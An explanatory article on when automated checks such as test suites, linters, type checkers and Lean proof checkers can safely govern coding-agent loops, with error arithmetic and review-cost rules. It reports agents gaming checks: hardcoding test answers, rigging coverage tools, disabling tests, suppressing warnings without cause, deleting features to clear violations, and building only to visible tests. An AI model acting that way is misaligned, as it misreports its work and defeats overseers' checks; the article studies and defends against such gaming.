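# When an automated check can safely close a feedback loop

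## What a check needs before a loop can run on it

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a software project's files and run commands. Its first attempt at a task is often wrong, so people pair it with an automated check, such as a compiler or test suite, that passes or fails each result. After a failure, the agent receives the error message and tries again. In a closed loop, no person takes part, and the check's result alone determines whether the agent retries or the project accepts the work.

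An agent in a closed loop can complete hundreds of tasks overnight without anyone having to read what it wrote, but any mistake that gets past the check goes straight into the project. Whether to close a loop therefore depends mostly on the check, and the answer varies a good deal with the kind of work.

### A loop at Spotify

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), a post on the music company's engineering blog, describes a loop that maintains thousands of software components. The agent gets a prompt and edits the code inside a locked-down container. It checks its work with a single tool whose workings are hidden from it. The tool runs a set of small programs selected by the component's contents. For example, a file named pom.xml activates the program for Maven, a build tool for Java. These programs format the code, build it and run its tests. If something fails, they return only the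 few relevant error lines to the agent. All of them run again before the agent can open a pull request (a set of code changes proposed for a project), and any failure blocks it. Engineers still review pull requests, so the closed loop covers retries but not acceptance. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* recommends a similar arrangement for the company's own coding agent, including listing the exact build and test commands in a file that the agent reads.

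Spotify ranks three ways a coding agent can fail. If the agent produces no pull request, someone does the job by hand, which is a minor annoyance. A pull request that fails the project's automated build and tests is worse, because an engineer has to decide whether to rescue it. A pull request that passes them but does the wrong thing is the worst, because reviewers have trouble spotting the error across thousands of components.

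An oracle is any procedure that decides whether a piece of work is right. A senior engineer is an oracle, but the oracles that matter for closed loops are automated. Intent is what the person who set the task wants, including what they never wrote down. No program measures intent directly, so an automated oracle uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as "all the tests pass". A false acceptance occurs when the check passes work that is wrong, and a false rejection when it fails work that is right. Spotify's worst case is a false acceptance. False rejections are usually easier to tolerate because they cause extra attempts and show up as stuck tasks, whereas nobody notices a false acceptance until something breaks.

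Reward hacking means satisfying the check in a way that defeats its purpose. The computer scientist John Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, reports agents that wrote the answers to specific test cases into the program, left out inconvenient benchmarks, and rigged the tool that measures how much code the tests exercise. Spotify's agents sometimes disabled unreliable tests that nobody had asked them to touch. A disabled test cannot fail, whatever the agent's reason for disabling it. To catch unrequested changes like these, the company added a model grader, which is a language model that scores or approves another model's work. The grader compares the finished change with the original prompt and vetoes about a quarter of sessions, after which the agent recovers about half the time. Spotify had not yet evaluated the grader, so it is unclear how often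 its vetoes are correct.

The last term is drift, which means that a check becomes less valid over time as the code, the rules, the public data or the agent changes. For example, a test suite written with last year's tax rates will fail a program that correctly uses this year's. Similarly, if a benchmark's solutions have since appeared online, an agent that looks them up will pass.

### Five questions for any check

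The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, names five properties of a task that make it easy to train an AI system on:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a given solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the check can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
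5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to the same problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Wei has in mind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt and the result is the reward. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he offers AlphaEvolve, Google's guess-and-check search system, as the best public example. A loop that only accepts or rejects attempts can do without the fifth property, though a score lets the agent see whether its attempts are improving. Regehr would also require the output to be easy to interpret, which Wei leaves out. A compiler warning that names the column as well as the line gives an agent more to act on, and a verification tool should return a concrete counterexample when it cannot confirm a property.

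*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives a second list, with three dimensions for judging a check. Scalability is whether the check can run as often as training requires. Faithfulness is how much of the real intent the verdict reflects. Robustness is whether the verdict stays faithful on unusual and hostile inputs, and under pressure from an agent that keeps improving. The team thinks most existing checks have only two of these properties. Unit tests, which run small pieces of a program against expected results, are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of the intent. Model graders are scalable and faithful, but a model can exploit them as it gets stronger. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are not enough of them.

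The lists differ most in how they treat the agent. Wei's "low noise" is a correlation between the check's verdict and the quality of an attempt, and it is known to hold only for the attempts on which it was measured. An agent that works against the check for long enough will produce attempts outside that set. Robustness is meant to cover this, but it combines two problems that need different fixes. The test files need to be locked if the agent can edit them, and a check that has become unsound over time needs to be reviewed again.

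In practice, there are five questions to ask about a check: what it costs, how long it takes, what it misses, whether the agent can influence it, and whether it stays valid. Cost and time both belong to scalability, but a cheap check can be slow, like a test run of several hours on an idle machine, and a quick one can be expensive, like an expert's glance. The third question covers faithfulness, along with Wei's objective truth and low noise. The last two split robustness into resistance to the agent's influence and validity over time.

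An example from Regehr illustrates the fourth question. He had an agent write transfer functions, pieces of compiler code that work out what a program's values could be. Such a function must be sound (never report anything false) and should be precise (report as much as it can). A useless function can meet either goal alone, since one that reports nothing is sound, and one that is allowed to report falsehoods can easily be precise. Because each goal had its own check, the agent had little room to cheat, and its results were better than anything Regehr had seen in a production compiler.

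### Is checking easier than producing?

Wei's law reflects an old intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Sudoku is the standard example. Complexity theory has a more precise version of this idea. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that many of these problems have no quick method for finding a solution. But NP includes only problems with quick checks by definition, so this isn't evidence that other problems are easy to check.

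A producer needs only one example and can choose one he understands, but a check has to give the right verdict on every possible input, including inputs someone chose to fool it. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

A reviewer can avoid having to judge arbitrary programs by sending back anything too tangled to follow and asking for a simpler version or a proof. This works when the trouble is visible, though it causes some false rejections. It doesn't catch work that looks clear but is wrong. A closed loop also needs a verdict that something is absent, such as a security hole in a program. Breaking in proves that a hole exists, but there is no comparable way to demonstrate that a program has none.

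The Qwen team holds that for today's coding agents, producing a sophisticated candidate solution is no longer difficult, and verifying it reliably has become the harder problem. This is partly because people often cannot state what they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that studies still repeatedly find that models verify more easily than they generate. It suggests that both views can hold, because applying a specification means judging something that already exists, while writing one means generating it from scratch.

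*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 agent tasks and asked each model to write a program that would pass or fail any proposed solution. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden tests, which the agent could not see or edit while it worked. The tests included unusual but valid solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attacks. Checks written by the best model overall, GPT-6-astra, rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. All 19 models were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work. In one banking task, the check's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless read-only query that the task allowed, so the check rejected all nine correct solutions. The agent had tried the check on its own solution, which left out the same query, and had never seen a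 correct solution pass. Established benchmarks can also have faulty checks, and the researchers had to drop 45 of their 267 original tasks for this reason, 35 of them because one benchmark counted skipped tests as passed.

The dispute is largely about two different jobs, running a check and writing one. Running a good check is usually easier than doing the work, but writing one that deserves trust can be harder than doing the work once, so the effort makes sense mainly when the check will run many times. Wei partly concedes this when he says that people can improve the asymmetry by preparing an answer key or a set of tests with ample coverage in advance, but someone still has to write those tests.

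People also use "hard to check" for two conditions that need different remedies. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy either because its goal is unclear or because its goal is clear but it is hard to find out whether anyone has reached it. Wei's example of a novel diet of only bison and broccoli is the second kind. Researchers broadly know what would count as evidence that the diet is healthy, but collecting it would take years. Money, patience or a well-chosen sample can help with that. Making a user interface feel polished is the first kind. Two competent designers with unlimited time might still disagree about whether an interface feels polished, and a faster check would only apply one designer's taste more quickly. Someone has to decide what is wanted before the check can be automated.

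### What retrying does to the errors

Suppose that the check exists and is decent. It passes all right work, and it passes wrong work with a small probability *f*. Suppose also that a share *p* of the agent's attempts at a task is right. Out of many attempts, a share *p* is right and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and accepted. The wrong share of accepted work is therefore

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

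Suppose an agent attempts a hundred tasks, fifty easy ones that it gets right 90% of the time and fifty hard ones that it gets right 1% of the time, and *f* is 5%. After one attempt at each task, the check has accepted about 48 results, of which about 6% are wrong. Most people could tolerate that error rate. Now suppose the agent retries every rejected task until a result passes.

| Attempt | Tasks tried | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Wrong share |
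|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 48.2 | 2.7 | 6% |
| Second | 51.8 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 33% |
| Third | 44.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 72% |
| All later ones | 41.6 | 41.6 | 34.6 | 83% |
| Total | | 100 | 41.9 | 42% |

Eventually all hundred tasks pass, but about 42% of the results are wrong. The check stays the same while the mix of tasks changes. The easy tasks pass early, leaving hard ones on which a wrong answer that passes is five times as likely as a right one. Attempts after the third add 7 right results and almost 35 wrong ones. Even with *f* at 1%, about 25% of the final results are wrong, because the outcome on the hard tasks depends on how *f* compares with *p*.

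The general argument comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models solve short programming exercises, accepted whatever passed the standard tests, and then applied a much larger set of tests to find the false acceptances. Retrying can't remove these, so they limit accuracy however much computing power is used. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, they estimated that 58% of tasks were easy (87% of attempts right) and the rest hard (13% right), and that a quarter of wrong solutions passed. In the formula above, those values give a wrong share of 16% after one attempt and 28% with unlimited retries. When they counted the harm of a false acceptance as four times the benefit of a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free.

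*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends the formula to checks that also reject right work. If right work passes with probability *τ*, the wrong share depends on *f* divided by *τ*, so rejecting half of all right work raises the wrong share as much as doubling *f*. This qualifies the earlier remark that false rejections are easy to tolerate, because in a loop with unlimited retries, each rejected right answer creates another chance for a wrong one to pass.

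All this arithmetic assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. Real attempts are not, so results can be better or worse than it predicts. In a loop like Spotify's, the agent sees why it failed, and a good error message can turn a task with *p* = 0.01 into one with *p* = 0.5, so the 42% shouldn't be read as a forecast for any particular loop. Errors also cluster. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight model graders, so adding similar checks lowers *f* far less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. He also found, on three sets of programming problems, that wrong solutions from more capable models pass the check more often.

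Worse, an agent that learns from the check can raise *f* by itself. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a data table from one web framework as a reusable library in another. The original table was the reference implementation, an existing program whose output counts as correct, and 222 tests compared the new table with it. In six runs the agents had no access to the tests, and they delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In eleven other runs the agents could use the tests as they worked, seeing only each test's name and whether it had passed, and all eleven ended with 221 or 222 passes. But in seven of those eleven, at least one of four core functions was in the demonstration page on which the tests ran, and the library's own version was missing or unused. One agent delivered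 a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

With only one task and two agents, we can infer little about how common the behaviour is. Ma and colleagues do not call it reward hacking, because the tests were fair and every correct solution would have passed them. Whatever it is called, a check that had looked strict was now accepting work that failed the request, and a value of *f* measured on the first six runs would not have predicted its value on the other eleven.

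### When a human reviewer is worth the money

Since some wrong work always gets through, the remaining decision is whether to pay a person to look at what the check has accepted. Reviewing one result saves, on average, the probability that it is wrong, times the loss if it is, times the chance that the reviewer notices. Human review pays when

cost of review < (wrong share) × (loss per error) × (share of errors the reviewer catches).

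Factories had a similar rule earlier: the statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in *Out of the Crisis* that a plant should often inspect either every incoming part or none, whichever makes the total cost lowest. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) calls this the all-or-none rule. Baudin (2017) describes the tipping point between the two as the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. Code needs the extra factor because reviewers miss things, and Spotify's experience suggests that they miss the most when there are many similar changes. Reviewers are also getting scarcer relative to the work. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, reports an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which AI makes work cheap to produce and people's capacity to check it becomes the bottleneck.

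To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose a reviewer costs $90 an hour and catches 70% of errors. An agent rewrites the wording of internal log messages, and each bad message costs $20 in staff time to notice and undo. If 6% of the messages are wrong, a ten-minute review of each one costs $15 and saves 84 cents on average. Even if every message were wrong, the review would save only $14.

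With a loss of $100 per error and a twenty-minute review at $30, the break-even wrong share is 43%. The loop in the table has a wrong share of 42% overall, so if we apply the rule to the average, we review nothing. If we apply it separately to each attempt number, we review everything that took three or more tries and leave alone whatever passed on the first or second. The only setup this needs is a count of the retries.

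If the agent instead writes a script that converts customers' billing records to a new format, an error corrupts the records and costs $50,000 to fix. An hour of review costs $90 and, if the same 6% of scripts are wrong, saves an average of $2,100 in repairs. The review would cost more than it saves only if fewer than about one in 390 scripts were wrong.

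## Lint and type warnings

A linter reads source code without running it and reports each place where the code breaks one of a fixed set of rules. The rules cover layout, naming, likely bugs and security holes. Pylint, a popular linter for Python, has about 450 kinds of warning, according to *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A type checker works out what kind of value each variable can hold, such as a number or text, and reports places where the kinds don't fit together, such as a call that passes text to a function that needs a number. Programmers call both tools static analysers.

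### Why a warning makes a small task

Hu and colleagues define a warning by its file, its line and the kind of rule broken. The agent therefore knows where to look and what is wrong there, and it can rerun the analyser to check whether it has finished. Programming tasks usually leave much of this open. The check takes seconds, or minutes if the agent also has to build and test the project. Most repairs change only a few lines, so anyone can undo one they dislike and keep the rest.

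In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how much better models repair rule violations when they are told where each violation is and what the repair should achieve. She planted 31 violations in proposed changes to ten open-source projects and had three Claude models repair them. Without help, the medium-sized model produced a repair that compiled and kept the new feature in 46% of runs. With the location and goal supplied by a commercial checker, which Wynter's own company sells, the figure rose to 90%. The models hardly needed help with mistakes visible in the code, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. They needed it for project-specific rules, such as a ban on console output in certain files, which off-the-shelf linters don't contain. Nine free analysers with standard settings found only 8 of the 31 violations.

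Fixing a warning is a small task only when the repair is local. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) showed models a security alert as soon as they had written the offending line. Alerts helped most when the fix was local, such as replacing one XML parser with a safer one. When the fix required restructuring the code, two of the three models often broke the program.

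### How CodeCureAgent handles a warning

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a loop built around SonarQube, an analyser that applies 479 rules to Java code by default. The loop handles one warning at a time.

First, an agent classifies the warning as real or a false alarm. It reads the rule's documentation and the nearby code, and searches the project for other uses of the same names. It then decides based on whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have violated it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking the program.

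A second agent edits the code. It fixes real warnings and silences false alarms, usually with a comment that makes SonarQube skip the line.

The edit then goes to an ordinary program called the change approver, which builds the project, runs SonarQube again to check that the old warning is gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the project's tests. If any of these fails, the agent receives the relevant error messages and tries again, within a limit of 40 steps.

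Classification comes first because obeying a rule can break a program. In one project, SonarQube reported that a private field called enchantName was unused and should be removed. But the class relied on Lombok, a Java library that generates routine code during the build. Lombok generated a constructor, the code that creates an object, with enchantName as one of its inputs. Removing the field would remove that input, so code calling the constructor would no longer compile and the build would fail. An agent that wasn't allowed to dismiss the warning could keep trying until its budget ran out. A later version of SonarQube makes an exception for this pattern.

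Sometimes the warning is right but the line it points to doesn't show how to fix it. A class called ChangeInfo had a public field, _number, which any other code could change. The rule's documentation suggests either making the field private and adding methods to read and set it, or making its value permanent. To choose between them, the agent has to check whether code elsewhere needs to change the value. Its fix made the field private and updated another program file and a test that had used the field directly. Naming the new methods get_number and set_number would have broken a naming rule twice, and the second SonarQube run would have caught that.

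Joos and colleagues tried the system on 1,000 warnings from 106 open-source Java projects. The approver accepted a change, which the paper calls a plausible fix, for 96.8% of them. It accepted 99.4% of one-line changes but only 75% of changes across several files. The average per warning was 2.9 cents in model fees and just over four minutes. Warnings that the agent never resolved cost 21 cents and took 14 minutes on average. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so a current agent would probably do better.

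The researchers also counted how many bad changes weaker checks would have let through. The full approver rejected 249 of the 1,000 changes, all of which would have passed with no checks. The build alone would have let through 123 of them, and the build plus the second SonarQube run would have let through 9. The tests therefore caught very little that the other two steps had missed. The counts are consistent with two explanations: lint repairs may rarely change what a program does, or the tests may seldom have exercised the edited lines.

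### What the approver accepts wrongly

One of the researchers read the results for 291 of the warnings, one for each rule the projects had broken. In this sample, 89.0% of the warnings had a plausible fix and 86.3% had a correct one. Eight changes, about 3% of the 259 plausible fixes, passed every step but were still wrong.

The true rate of false acceptance is higher, because the 89.0% counts only warnings that the agent had classified correctly. In the same sample, 19 of the 100 warnings that the agent dismissed as false alarms were real. Suppressions almost always pass the approver (303 of 304 did in the full set), so these 19 are very likely false acceptances too. If we include them, roughly one accepted change in ten was wrong. The sample weights rare and common rules equally, so the rate in everyday use could differ.

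Retrying adds little to this problem. Accepted fixes took about 1.5 proposals on average, so few came from late attempts, where wrong results are more common.

A few of the wrong results may be hard to spot even by hand. One warning concerned archives that expand to an enormous size and exhaust a computer's resources. The agent's fix limited the compression ratio, but two tests failed because their files exceeded the limit, and the fix passed only after the agent raised it. None of the approver's steps checks whether the higher limit still stops an attack. The agent may also edit tests that it considers mistaken. In one project it was right to do so, because a test that imitated Windows was splitting text at the wrong line endings. But the approver can't tell whether such an edit corrects a test or weakens it.

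So far, the goal has been to satisfy the rule itself. A cleared warning is a much less reliable sign of success when the goal is a secure program. Lunghi and colleagues used 73 Python tasks chosen because analysers flag typical solutions to them. In all 12 comparisons, feeding the alerts to the models significantly raised the share of programs that worked and triggered no alerts, but the share that a model grader judged both working and secure rose significantly in only two. On another set of tasks, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test.

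The same experiments produced a worse version of the Lombok case. One set of tasks required a web server to accept connections from other machines, a setting that a common security rule flags. The prompt told the models to prioritise the task over the analyser's advice, but in 79 of 83 cases they followed the analyser. This typically removed the warning but left a server that other machines couldn't reach.

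### Silencing the warning

The easiest way to pass this check without fixing the code is to suppress the warning, usually with one comment. Analysers allow this because some warnings are mistaken. NOSONAR, the preferred suppression comment in CodeCureAgent, switches off every SonarQube warning on its line. Type checkers also have types that bypass most checking. For example, TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, accepts almost any use of a value with the type "any". In both cases, the next run can report no warnings while the fault is still in the code.

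A loop can't forbid all suppression, though. CodeCureAgent classed 30.4% of the 1,000 warnings as false alarms, and even if a fifth of those labels were wrong, about a quarter of all warnings would still need to be suppressed. One false alarm concerned a function, compareNewerIsGreater, that deliberately passed its two inputs in reverse order to compareNewerIsLower to get the opposite comparison. An agent that isn't allowed to suppress such a warning can pass the check only by rewriting working code.

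The 19 wrong dismissals in 100 are the most direct evidence of how often an agent suppresses warnings without cause. They come from a system with a separate decision step, so an agent told only to clear the warnings may well do worse. The rate probably also depends on the rule. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the model that did best on warnings about inconsistent indentation classified 248 of 252 correctly, but it got only 7 of 21 right for warnings about "magic numbers", which are unnamed numeric constants in code.

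Evidence about escape-hatch types is less direct. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared 545 agent-written pull requests with 269 by people, all of which changed TypeScript types. The agents added "any" 2.16 times per pull request on average, and the people 0.24 times. This doesn't establish that the agents were trying to get past the checker, and one of them, GitHub Copilot, removed "any" more often than it added it. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) compares two tools that add types to Python programs. Both left similar numbers of type-checker alarms, so ranking them by alarms would not have shown that one used the Python equivalent of "any" on its own 82.3% more often.

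A model can also clear a warning by deleting the code that triggers it. In Wynter's experiment, the largest model, working alone, cleared the violations in 44 of 125 runs by removing the new feature, usually by deleting a file that the pull request had added. Counting every run that cleared the violations as a success would have given this model a score of 80%, but it made real repairs in only 45% of its runs.

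### Rules against suppression

Written instructions are a weak remedy. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents ignored explicit logging instructions 67% of the time, and it suggests enforcing such requirements with linters. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) found in over 5,000 runs that the only rules that helped on their own were prohibitions. This might favour "do not add suppressions" over "write clean code", but randomly chosen rules helped as much as rules picked by experts, so the wording may not matter much.

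A lint rule doesn't guarantee repairs either. *Codified-guidance-is-insufficient*, an anonymous note on faults in AI-generated code, describes a project with 1,066 comments that silence a single error-handling rule. It is unclear whether agents or people wrote the comments.

Some tools therefore check the suppressions themselves. thai-lint's *Lazy ignores linter* searches for comments that silence common analysers and requires a written reason and a person's approval for each. A reviewer can judge the reason, but an agent can write a plausible one as easily as it can write the comment, so the approval probably matters more.

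Another approach is to tolerate old violations and refuse new ones. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes how the JavaScript linter lets a team enable a stricter rule in a project that already breaks it many times. ESLint lists the existing violations in a file stored with the code, and the rule then applies in full to anything new. In a closed loop, the agent must not be able to edit that file, because it could then add its own violations to the list.

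The best-measured counter-rule is the one against deletion. Wynter ran the commercial checker with and without a component that reports removed files. With the component on, the number of runs that ended with the feature removed fell from 19 to 7 for the small model, from 29 to 2 for the medium one and from 17 to 0 for the large one. Each count is out of 125 runs. The component also raised the cost per change by 13% to 42%, because more runs needed a second session. It looks only at whole files, and 21 Python repairs across the experiment kept the file but deleted the behaviour the pull request had added. Required reasons and limits on suppressions don't seem to have had a comparable test, so how well they work is still mostly a guess.

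It is reasonable to count the suppressions and escape-hatch types before and after each change, and to hold back any change that raises the count until a person has read it. A two-minute reading costs $3 with the same reviewer as before, who costs $90 an hour and catches 70% of errors. If 19% of the suppressions are bad, the reading is worth the money when a wrongly hidden warning would cost more than about $23, which few warnings about naming or layout would.

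Bugs and security problems can cost far more, and they made up 12.3% of CodeCureAgent's 1,000 warnings. If the agent suppresses these as often as the rest, a person would have about 37 suppressions to read per thousand warnings. Reading them would cost roughly $110, on top of $29 in model fees.

Suppressions can also become obsolete. In ten Python projects, Hu and colleagues found that 50.8% of the 1,873 suppressions no longer hid anything, often because someone had since fixed the underlying problem. A leftover comment can hide a new warning that later appears in the same place. Of the 1,537 suppressions whose histories they traced, 59 had hidden at least 184 later warnings, probably unintentionally. ESLint reports an error when an entry in its suppressions file no longer matches a violation, and Cobbs (2025), in *RFR*, discusses a proposed warning of this kind for the Java compiler. An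 agent can usually clear such a report by deleting the entry, one of the few cases where deletion is the right repair.

### Comparing the compiled program

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript programs. JavaScript lets any variable hold any kind of value, so mistakes often surface only when the program runs. The agents annotate each function with the types it expects, and TypeScript's checker reports where these annotations conflict with the code.

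Old programs often lack a good test suite, so the system checks every edit for damage by translating the code into plain JavaScript and comparing the result with a translation of the original. The translation drops type annotations, which exist only for the checker, so the two results match if an agent has only annotated the code. If they differ, the agent has altered the program itself, and the system alerts it.

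A test suite tries a program on a limited number of inputs, whereas two identical programs run in the same environment behave identically on every input. Checking that two programs are identical is therefore a very strict test of preserved behaviour, and it requires no knowledge of what the program is for. It works only because the task requires the program to stay exactly as it was. The check also rejects harmless rewrites, and it would be useless for a bug fix, which is supposed to change the program.

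The comparison can't show whether the types are right, because it discards them before comparing the programs. Suppose a function adds a delivery charge of 5 to a price, and prices arrive as numbers from a data file. An agent annotates the price as text. The compiled program is unchanged, so the comparison passes. The type checker may pass it too, since it often has no information about the file's contents. Later, a developer trusts the annotation and passes the text "20". JavaScript joins the two values instead of adding them, producing "205" as the total.

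Pohle ran the system on two company programs totaling 81,000 lines of code. It cleared all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for $25, a job that had earlier taken an experienced developer a working day. It also left 409 suppression comments. Pohle counts 383 of these as necessary because the agents could not have removed the error without changing what the program does. The other 26 were avoidable, for example where an agent silenced an error everywhere it appeared instead of fixing its single source. The agents marked suspected bugs for a person to review and gave a neutral explanation for code that was valid but impossible to type. They therefore cleared many of the errors by sorting them rather than fixing them, which is useful, but a count of zero remaining errors doesn't show the difference.

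Pohle leaves the correctness of the annotations to later type checking and manual review. These results cover only the first of three planned phases. The second will require explicit types throughout, and the comparison can still check that work. The third enables the strictest checks, which often require changes to the program itself, such as handling a missing value. Because these changes deliberately alter the compiled code, Pohle plans to rely on generated tests or manual verification for that phase.

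## Proof checkers

Comparing two compiled programs covers every input, but it works only when the program is supposed to stay the same. A proof checker also covers every input, and it works for new programs and new mathematics, but someone first has to state in a formal language exactly what should be true.

The best-known AI proofs of 2026 use Lean, a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs.

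### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof, which is a formal object that spells out every step. People and agents usually write short commands called tactics, such as one that starts a proof by induction, and Lean expands these into the full object. A small program called the kernel then checks the object against the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

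The kernel is a type checker. In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. If an agent passes this function a proof of C, a statement that looks a lot like A, and presents the result as a proof of B, the kernel rejects it because the types don't match.

An agent's eloquence makes no difference to whether a proof checker accepts its proof. A tired referee or a model grader might accept "it clearly follows that", but a proof object can't contain that phrase in place of a step, so the agent has to supply the missing step.

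The kernel can check a proof that a program halts despite Turing's result about halting, because it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The agent has to prove that one particular program halts, for example by naming a whole number that gets smaller on every pass through a loop and can't fall below zero. If the agent can't find a proof, the kernel rejects the work even if the program does halt, so the errors are false rejections.

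Checking a proof also takes far less work than finding one. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents translated the known proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents produced about six billion tokens (the fragments of text that models write). The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost of those tokens at $300,000, based on the list price of a similar model.

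For comparison, the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, runs to 17 million lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records a complete check by an independently written kernel that took under 28 minutes. Compiling the source code beforehand takes longer. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has led a separate project to formalise Fermat's theorem since 2024, found that on a 96-core machine Anthropic's proof took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

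### When a true theorem misleads

The kernel establishes that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the theorem means what it was supposed to mean. Consider this theorem about Lean's natural numbers, which are 0, 1, 2 and so on:

for every natural number *n*, *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0.

Natural numbers can't be negative, and subtracting one from another in Lean must always return a natural number. Lean therefore defines the result as 0 whenever the second number is larger, so 3 − 4 = 0. The theorem is true and the kernel correctly accepts it, although a reader thinking of integers would expect −1 and may suspect a bug.

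Defining subtraction on natural numbers to return 0 when the result would be negative can make a safety guarantee worthless. Suppose a payments program stores balances as natural numbers, and its owner asks an agent to prove that no withdrawal leaves a negative balance. The agent proves that balance − amount ≥ 0 in one line, because no natural number is negative. A customer with $20 can still withdraw $50, leaving a balance of 0 and costing the bank $30. If the owner states the theorem about integers instead, it is false for this program, since 20 − 50 = −30. The agent then has to change the program to get a proof accepted, for example by making it refuse any withdrawal larger than the balance.

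A statement's meaning also depends on the definitions of its terms. According to a technical note from Anthropic, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal in the Fermat project, and the agents wrote everything else. If an agent misstates an intermediate result, that result may be useless, but it can't change the meaning of the final theorem. A reader needs to check the final statement and the definitions it uses, which in this case come from Mathlib but in other projects may be written by the agent.

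A small change in a theorem's statement can make it false or too weak. The release containing the Riemann proof also has three theorems about related functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that two of these need a strict inequality to exclude zeros on the edge of the region. With "less than or equal to" in place of "less than", they would be false. This kind of error shows up because nobody can prove a false theorem. A statement that is accidentally too weak does more harm, because the proof still goes through and doesn't reveal the error.

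On 26 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced. The kernel's check of the weaker theorem is still valid, but the rest of the announced result depends on the written argument. For Anthropic's proof, AI models compared the Lean version with the printed one, and the Lean code was reviewed by other instances of the same models, which may well share the same misreadings.

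AI translation of mathematics into Lean used to be much worse. In May 2026, Meta presented Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks in a paper that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes as riddled with errors. By November, independent experts were satisfied with several much larger translations, including one of the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. The startup behind that translation reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. Human referees had missed these errors, so ordinary peer review isn't obviously more reliable than AI translation into Lean.

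### Added axioms and bugs in the checker

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard ones, and an agent can add more. It could declare the theorem itself as an axiom, or use "sorry", a placeholder that Lean provides for unfinished proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor's double blue check marks can appear beside a theorem even when the theorem relies on an earlier result that contains a "sorry". A command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on reveals both methods.

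The same manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious code and recommends checking them with a tool named comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate file that the agent can't edit. Comparator builds the agent's proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel and checks that it proves the statement in the file. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems works this way. People carefully review each new problem, and comparator then verifies the solutions automatically, so the loop is closed only for proofs.

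The checking software can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean can speed up a calculation by compiling it and accepting the result, which adds an axiom to the proof. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an enormous position, the function's logical definition returned nothing, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and any theorem follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's.

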